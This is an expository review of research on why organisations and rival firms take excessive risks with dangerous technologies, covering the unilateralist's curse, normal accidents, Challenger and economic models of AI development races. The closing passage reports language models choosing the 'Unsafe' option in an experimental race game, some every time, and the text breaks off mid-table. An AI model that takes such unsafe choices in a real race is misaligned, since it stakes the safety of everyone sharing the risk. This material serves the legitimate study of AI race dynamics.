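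An early bad result can end experiments. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Suppose a technology is equally likely to gain 30 or lose 10 each time a firm uses it, for an average gain of 10. If each firm abandons it after a loss on the first trial, half of the firms will give up a technology that is profitable on average. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that people who avoid what seems bad correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, because they gather no more evidence on the options they have dropped.

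Firms that learn from experience are likely to keep a technology whose disasters are rare. If its yearly chance of disaster is 1%, the first trial will almost certainly go well, and the firm will wait 100 years on average for the disaster that reveals its mistake. Learning from experience is therefore better at removing technologies that often cause small losses than those that occasionally cause very large ones, so a firm can end up with the wrong technologies even if it has no taste for danger.

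Firms also misread technologies that do not fit the way they are organised. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied makers of photolithographic aligners, machines used to manufacture computer chips. Leading firms repeatedly lost their position when new machines used much the same components but combined them differently. Engineers at Kasper, an established maker, examined a successful Canon machine and judged it to be a copy of their own. Kasper's departments matched the parts of its old machine, but the important difference was in how the parts worked together.

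Clayton Christensen placed more emphasis on customers. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he describes how the disk-drive maker Seagate had working prototypes of a smaller drive in 1985. Managers shelved the project because Seagate's main customers, who made desktop computers, wanted more storage. Makers of portable computers then bought small drives from a new firm. Seagate delayed a workable technology, but not to keep a newcomer out, as the incumbent in Gilbert and Newbery's model pays to do. Evidence of such spending can therefore help to distinguish deliberate suppression from neglect, a distinction that is also at issue in the case of Kodak and digital photography.

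Christensen's theory is less general than its fame suggests. In 2015, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's own examples and found that only seven fitted all four main elements of the theory. Some of the firms faced problems that reorganising would not have solved, such as high costs inherited from the past.

### When one mistaken firm is enough

If any one of several firms can release a dangerous technology, whether it is released depends on the most optimistic firm. Suppose five firms each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten firms, that chance rises to 65%.

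When several decision-makers can each start a project alone, harmful projects go ahead too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each decision-maker estimates a project's value with a random error and proceeds if the estimate is positive, so one overestimate is enough to start a harmful project. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting a few to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

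Profit makes the problem worse. If the prospect of revenue raised each firm's chance of a mistaken launch from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five would launch would rise from 41% to 67%. These figures assume that the firms err independently, but firms that hire from the same universities and run the same tests may all be wrong together. If each firm's chance were 10% and their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of any launch would be 10% rather than 41%, but any mistaken launch would involve all five firms.

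The unilateralist's curse can lead firms to release too many dangerous products, but it can also block an agreement to slow down if every firm must consent. If five firms would all benefit from a common safety standard and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the standard fails 41% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence or, where they cannot, demand a higher estimated benefit before acting. A sensible bidder at an auction makes a similar adjustment, bidding less because winning suggests that the other bidders saw less value. In one version of their model, estimates typically err by as much as projects' true values typically vary. Measured in units of that size, the estimate must exceed 0 for a lone decision-maker to act, 0.54 for each of two and 1 for each of four. A majority vote would be more effective still.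 If five firms each had a 10% error rate, a majority would wrongly approve the harmful project less than 1% of the time.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. He expects the curse to matter most for very rare and very large harms, for poorly regulated areas and for new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. His reply is persuasive for products that must pass someone else's test before they reach the public, but much less so when the developer's own test is the last one.

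### Whether organisations can manage hazardous technology

A firm that correctly decides to use a dangerous technology must still run it safely for years. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that this is impossible for technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, and in a tightly coupled system a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called accidents in such systems normal because a combination of small faults will sooner or later cause a serious one.

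Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. The cooling pumps failed, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and a relief valve stuck open while a control room light indicated that it had shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and reduced the flow when it needed more. Perrow thought extra safety devices can make things worse because they add more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict some other technologies instead of trying to manage them better.

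In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a gradual process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people in January 1986. Hot gas had been damaging the rubber seals, or O-rings, in the shuttle's boosters for years. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to consider it acceptable and widened the range of what they regarded as normal. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, and she found that it happened even though people mostly followed the rules. Others have since applied the term to Boeing's 737 MAX.

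On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. They could not prove their case, and their managers overruled them. The evidence existed, but the people discussing it had compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above.

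Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The 24 earlier flights could not show which estimate was right, because even at the engineers' figure there was a 79% chance of completing all 24 without a loss.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts was more hopeful. From the 1980s they studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. Authority also moved to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could stop operations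 if they saw a danger. Researchers call such bodies high-reliability organisations.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the two schools using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. The absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better, and that the military had often failed to learn from such events because reporting them honestly would have brought blame.

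The Berkeley studies show that good management can reduce accidents. But the organisations they covered ran fairly settled technologies, had generous funding and faced no rival that would take their business if they paused. A company racing to build a technology that changes every few months lacks these advantages. It could still copy particular practices, such as letting junior staff halt a test.

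### Which predictions can fail

Together, these theories can explain almost any decision after the fact. A struggling firm that gambles can be said to have been below its aspiration level, one that becomes cautious to have been thinking of survival, and one that does nothing to have had rigid routines. Greve remarks that there are enough organisations in the world to find cases for any theory of why they change, including one based on sunspots. A sufficiently flexible theory can also fit findings that seem to conflict, such as those on corporate fraud. Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley (2007) found more misreported accounts among firms performing far below their peers, while Yuri Mishina and colleagues (2010) found more illegal conduct among those performing above them.

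Such a theory becomes testable when researchers specify the aspiration level and the survival point before they look at the decision. INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020) reports that Cyert and March's claims about poor performance had little evidence for 30 years, until Greve realised in 1993 that he could test them with radio-station data he had collected for another purpose. When he and Audia reviewed the field in 2006, they found only six studies of how performance below the aspiration level affected firms' risk-taking. Four found that firms took more risk. The other two found that they took less, contrary to their own hypotheses.

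*Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* pools 259 results from 154 studies and finds stronger evidence that poor results make firms search for alternatives than that they make firms change. The difference matters for dangerous technologies because a company can investigate one for years without adopting it. *Aspirations or survival* describes four randomised experiments that directed people's attention to either an aspiration level or survival. In the first, people who focused on an aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than above it.

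Other predictions can be tested in similar ways. If the hot stove effect is real, firms that had a bad first trial of a technology should still underrate it years later, and a subsidy for a second trial should change their minds. If normalisation of deviance is occurring, a company should loosen its written safety limits after each anomaly it survives, which an outsider could check by comparing the dates. Perrow's theory is harder to refute because he rated industries' complexity and coupling by his own judgment. Without an agreed way to measure either, anyone can reclassify a system after it has failed.

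## Economic models of rivals who share a risk of disaster

Rival firms can together take too much risk even when none of them misjudges the danger, because each bears only part of the risk it creates by moving fast. Economists and philosophers have modelled this in several ways since 2013. The models differ on whether firms can restrain each other without a regulator and whether it helps if rivals can see each other's progress.

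### A race in which cutting safety wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. "Enmity", e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. It is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as the team's own and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster.

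When every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the leader's choice of safety s determines whether the second team tries to win. The second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ, or accept defeat for a payoff of (1 − e)s. It accepts defeat only if s is no more than Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose and still win. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the lead is only 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

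Small leads are more common when there are more teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and give the average risk of disaster with n teams. When μ is no greater than e, it is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving e, the enmity between teams, lowers the two-team risk from 67% to 42%. According to the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams and extra enmity do the most harm when risk-taking matters more than skill, which in the model means a low μ.

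Knowledge of each other's progress can also raise the danger. Suppose two teams, with μ = 2 and e = 1, know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety would improve a team's chance of winning by at most enough to offset the extra danger. If both capabilities become public, the average risk rises from zero to 42%. Teams that discover they are nearly level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so each has to keep undercutting the other.

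Bova and colleagues use the model to study a "windfall clause", a promise by each firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. The promise makes losing the race less bad. Suppose two firms, again with μ and e both 1, pledge half of the prize to causes and value each dollar given at 60% of a dollar kept. By the model's formulas, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping the whole prize, even though the winner gives away half the prize. The weak point is enforcement, since a firm that won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

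In this model, each team makes one choice and never gets to react to anyone else's. Real firms watch each other for years.

### How far a race goes before firms stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can react to each other. Both develop at the same speed until they stop. Each can stop only once, and each sees immediately when the other does. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

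A firm should keep developing a technology as long as the proportional gain in future profits from one more step exceeds the chance that the step destroys them. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and has a 2% chance of destroying them, the firm continues, but it stops if the chance is 4%. The discount rate makes no difference, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

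Suppose the two firms divide a prize of fixed size. A firm with technology x facing a rival with technology y gets the share

e^(0.4x) / (e^(0.4x) + e^(0.4y)).

Economists call this a logit rule. One more step raises the firm's share by a proportion equal to 0.4 times the rival's share, so the gain shrinks as the rival's share falls. Let the hazard be 0.05t, where t is the level of the leading technology. A firm whose rival is stuck at zero stops when 0.4/(e^(0.4t) + 1) equals 0.05t, which happens near t = 2.3, when the firm has about 72% of the prize. If the firms are tied, the gain from one more step is always 0.4 × ½ = 0.2, and the hazard does not reach 0.2 until t = 4.

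Fudenberg and Koh prove that if both firms are rational and know it, the race ends between these two points in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans that neither firm would want to change alone. For example, the firms cannot agree to stop together at t = 3. The hazard there is only 0.15, so if one stopped, the other would go on and take some of its share. At t = 4, the other firm would no longer want to go on, so a firm that stops can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

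If both firms stop at t = 4, each gets half of the prize, the same as if neither had started. But they have run a 33% risk of losing everything, compared with 12% for a race that ends at t = 2.3. They gain nothing from the race because the size of the prize is fixed. If better technology also enlarged the market, some of the development would be worth the risk to both.

The rule changes if the danger persists after development stops, as Gan's state hazard does. A firm then takes another step only if its profit would rise by a proportion greater than the increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 5% and one more step would permanently add one percentage point to the yearly hazard. If the existing hazard is 5%, the firm takes the step only if its profit would rise by more than 10%. If the existing hazard is 15%, the threshold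 falls to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because firms that already face great danger have less future profit to protect.

### Slow detection and distrust

Stopping first is much less attractive if the rival takes a long time to notice, because the firm that stops falls behind while its rival's development keeps the danger going. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which, if their unit of time is a year, a firm's own development raises its profit by 50% a year and its rival's lowers it by 25%. The discount rate is 10%, and disaster would come after one year on average. If both firms stop now, each gets the equivalent of 10 years of its current profit. If both race until the disaster, each gets 1.18 years' worth. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets only 0.74 years' worth.

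If the firms trust each other to be rational, they will fail to stop only if each is very slow to learn that the other has stopped. In this example, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to detect, and even then stopping together is another equilibrium. If stops are detected sooner, the firms always stop eventually. They may still go too far, since each would like the other to stop first, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection time.

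More damage comes from distrust, when each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, however great the danger. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to a firm that thinks its rival has only a 1 in 12 chance of being rational.

| Average time to detect a stop | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 4 years | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
| 2 years | Always race until disaster |
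| 1 year | Always race until disaster |
| 6 months | Stopping first can pay, so a race to disaster is no longer certain |

As firms get quicker at detecting whether a rival has stopped, outcomes first get worse and then improve, because there are two ways to end the race. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows. Quick detection helps here, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Alternatively, both can stop on an agreed date without waiting for proof. Quick detection undermines this plan, because a firm loses little by continuing briefly past the date until it sees that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

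In this example, the harm arises only for a narrow range of beliefs about whether the rival is rational. A firm that put the chance of a rational rival at 1 in 3 would be willing to stop first at all four detection times. That little trust is enough only because the disaster is so close, and a milder hazard would require more trust.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI capability can at full speed. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability exceeds what existing safety work can handle. The firms are "pacing" when both advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

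Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 30% and lowers its rival's by 20%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same at every point above the safe level. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race at full speed and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. When both race, they gain 5 percentage points of extra growth, so both firms prefer that outcome if the hazard is below 5% a year.

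Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing to the safe pace, the leader gives up half of the 30% growth that comes from its own development, but it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is above 15%, slowing down is worthwhile even against this rival, so permanent racing is not an equilibrium. If the hazard is between 5% and 15%, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria. The firms would be better off at the safe pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.

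In general, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed at which safety advances, as a fraction of full speed, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own development, and β is the loss from its rival's. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%. Racing would then have a smaller advantage over pacing, so a smaller hazard would deter it. However, if capability is already far above the safe level, safety may take so long to catch up that both firms prefer to keep racing.

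When the hazard is low, an agreement between the firms would not help, because they race by choice. They count only their own lost profits, so they accept a hazard of 4% a year, which means a 33% chance of disaster within ten years.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a firm's new capability earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to its rival. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead its rival cannot close. The table shows how long the delay can be before pacing breaks down in the example, with a discount rate of 15%.

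| Yearly hazard above the safe level | Longest delay at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Firms do not pace at any delay |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

With any delay, a race between both firms is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, although Fudenberg and Koh use a looser definition of equilibrium for this case. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. A firm could do this by letting an outside evaluator, such as the AI-testing organisation METR, follow the work from inside the company.

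### How much competition speeds things up

The examples above show the direction of the incentives, but their numbers are invented. Gan tries to estimate plausible sizes for these incentives. In Gan's model, three AI developers each choose a constant share of their computing power to spend on research into stronger models. A developer that reaches the end of the dangerous period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Delay gives safety research more time, which usually reduces the total danger.

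A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough hazard. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, the developers lose only the monthly discount rate of 0.25% by waiting, because delay does not change who wins. The month is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. For a racing developer, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

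N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The first term is three times the discount rate because the developer ignores the two thirds of the expected loss that fall on its rivals. The second term, which is much larger, is the value of the prize the developer might lose by waiting.

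| | Share of computing power for research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with a common rule, and making the prize independent of speed removes 63 of them, or 91%. This figure overstates the importance of the prize because the two causes of the extra risk, the contest for the prize and the shared hazard, multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the loss gives every private gain, including the gain from winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger. If each developer first has to count the whole loss from its own research, the contest accounts for only 39% of the difference. Averaged over the two orders in which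 the causes can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% and the shared hazard for 35%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share is 44%, and the shared hazard accounts for the larger part.

If one developer alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A milder rule that delayed all three developers by at most 12 months would lower the risk further, to 47%.

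More safety research does not remove the incentive to race either. If every developer devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing developers would also raise their research share to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets developers choose their speed.

The risk of disaster also rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, it is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. These figures assume that adding a developer does not by itself make the industry more dangerous. If each new developer adds its own hazard, the existing ones may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which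 adds market structure to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. As Gan describes their result, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, so the result does not depend on new competitors adding computing power.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His method of setting the strength of competition fails if the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. They did not ask specifically about unrestrained development, which should be more dangerous, but a reader who accepts their figures has little reason to rely on the 69 months.

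Gan's model also relies heavily on the assumption that delay makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, each extra month would only prolong exposure to existing models, and even a common rule would not slow development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* relies heavily on the same assumption, since its firms can pace development only because safety keeps advancing.

The two models predict different behavior when the danger is great. Gan's developers race at a 75% risk of catastrophe, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace once the hazard is high enough. One reason is that Gan's developers choose a research share once and keep it, so they cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust their speed at any time. Gan acknowledges that the result could change if developers' strategies responded to visible leads.

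### Whether rivals should see each other's progress

Information about a rival encourages risk-taking in one model and discourages it in another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable the others are and then make a single choice. They know when cutting safety would win the race, and they cannot respond to each other later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can speed up too, and the prospect of this response keeps both slow.

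Which economic model fits AI better depends on whether one system could give its developer a permanent lead. Companies that release new systems every few months can respond to each other many times. But if a permanent lead were possible, the last stage of the race would be more like a single choice, and rivals who knew they were level might cut safety when it mattered most.

The effect of faster detection also depends on trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms are rational and that each knows the other is. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms may doubt each other's rationality, and detecting violations somewhat faster can then destroy an agreement to stop together without making any firm willing to stop first. Among firms that barely trust each other, a disclosure rule that cuts detection time from four years to one could therefore backfire, while a rule that cuts it to a few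 months might succeed.

Gan considers a more radical form of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes its capabilities research. Nobody can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also moves the whole industry forward, so its own benefit from earlier arrival shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the danger. Developers therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, even though nobody sets a speed limit.

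This works only if publication is complete and immediate. The contest partly returns if companies keep some research private or delay releases, since a company that releases a model six months after building it has a six-month head start. Publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of the model. A developer that published alone would give up its lead while its competitors kept theirs, so a rule would have to bind all of them. Today's open models are weak evidence for or against Gan's result, because companies often release them while keeping their newest research private.

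An inspector can monitor how a company uses its computers without publishing its discoveries. Monitoring would help firms see whether their rivals are keeping an agreement, but it would not stop the first firm to develop the technology from winning the prize.

### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies, whose reputations suffer when the chatbot makes a mistake. Both the provider and the businesses can pay for additional safety training.

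Tsoy finds that competing agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch agencies. Suppose five agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and pay for extra training themselves, and doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies do about 1.9 times as much training as would maximise the industry's profit.

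Tsoy's agencies, like Gan's developers, want to take business from their rivals, but they do so by having fewer accidents, whereas the developers add to the danger by arriving sooner.

Adding competitors does not always make products safer. As the number of agencies grows, each one sells less and has less reason to spend on its own training. The provider spends more when it has more customers, because one improvement serves all of them. It may still spend too little, because it collects in fees only part of what the improvement is worth to the agencies. Fiercer competition between the agencies does not reliably raise the provider's spending, and tends to lower it if the agencies pay by the amount of text the model processes.

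Tsoy's model has only one provider, so there is no race to develop the technology, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model is an answer to the claim that competition always reduces safety, but it does not contradict the models in which rivals share a risk of disaster.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the more general case for market incentives. Buyers who know how safe each product is will pay less for a dangerous one. A careless company can also lose its reputation, face lawsuits and attract stricter regulation. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about the expected harm, companies would spend the right amount on safety.

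Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, thought these incentives were probably weaker for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model themselves, just as airline passengers cannot evaluate aviation software. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product and so cannot punish the company by buying from someone else. The paper's example is facial recognition, which a government could use to suppress political speech.

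Market incentives are even less effective at preventing a shared disaster. A travel agency that has a hundred small accidents a year will lose customers to one that has ten, but customers cannot learn from experience which developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe that has never happened. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a catastrophe also ends the profits of both the careful firm and the careless one, so the careful firm gains no customers from it.

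The case for expecting a race also has a weak point, because it assumes a large advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and benefit from clearer regulation, and that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If they do so in AI, companies have much less reason to cut safety for speed. In Gan's model, if arriving early improved a developer's odds only half as strongly, racing developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%.

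Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety easier: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a firm that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates. In the later models, improving one of these conditions can be useless or even harmful if another is missing. For example, faster detection reduces a firm's loss from stopping first, but in *Racing to Ruin* it also reduces its loss from cheating by waiting.

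Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but stress that this is a pessimistic simplification because employees and investors also care how the companies' products affect people. The formal models also simplify by assuming that firms compare risks and rewards correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people in such a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position relative to their rival.

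## Laboratory experiments on races between developers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people small sums to run imaginary technology companies. The players cut safety about 58% of the time. They did so almost equally often whether the greatest possible risk to themselves was 60% or 90%, and the taste for risk they showed in an earlier task did not predict their choices.

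### The rules of the race

Each player competed against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each.

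Players also earned more in each round by choosing Unsafe. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% risk. Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback.

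The table shows the average number of points a player could expect if both players chose one option and kept to it.

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, matching the rival's choice is better.

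### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and players' taste for risk to affect their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% level and 56.4% at the 90% level. One possible reason is that both levels reward matching the rival. The experiment measured taste for risk by having each player pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an equal chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

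The group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more often than the other two groups. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but this group was added later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, and account for paired players' influence on each other.

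After the preregistered hypotheses failed, the researchers did an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, which produced the results that gave the paper its title. The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rivals. In the fullest regression, players who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the same round. In the preregistered type of regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the odds ratio is only 1.3 and is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

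The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice. But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

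Two features of the game make this result hard to interpret. First, a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders tend to be people who prefer Unsafe. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. Second, losers cannot suffer a setback. A player who no longer expects to catch up should therefore choose Unsafe in every remaining round, because it earns more points and carries no risk. These choices would look like fear of falling behind, even though the player only wanted the extra points.

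### Four simple strategies

To explain the players' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Two are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, but Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe. In a simulated population of 100, individuals tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random.

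Always Safe does badly because it never responds to its rival's choices. In a nine-round race, a rival that chooses Unsafe once and then Safe wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one Unsafe choice carries a risk of only 10%, so the rival can expect about 99 points instead of the 59 it would get from a tie.

When individuals reliably copy the better strategy, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the copying strategy that starts with Unsafe at 60%, and the copying strategy that starts with Safe (Conditionally Safe) at 90%. Conditionally Safe does well at 90% because it loses the race against a rival that always chooses Unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up, and cannot suffer a setback. It earns 0.6 points in that round and 2 points in each of the other eight, in which it also chooses Unsafe, for a total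 of 16.6. Choosing Unsafe from the start would earn only 7 on average.

This version of the model predicts that players will almost always choose Unsafe at the two lower risk levels and almost never at 90%, which is very different from what people did. The model fits the data only if copying is very unreliable. At the best-fitting setting, an individual who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 points more adopts the better one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model also cannot be used to test whether falling behind makes people take risks, because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

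### Language models in the same race

A company might leave decisions like these to an AI system. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. The team also included Fernández Domingos and Han. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices for people, excluding the first round, and for five of the models.

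| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | People | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
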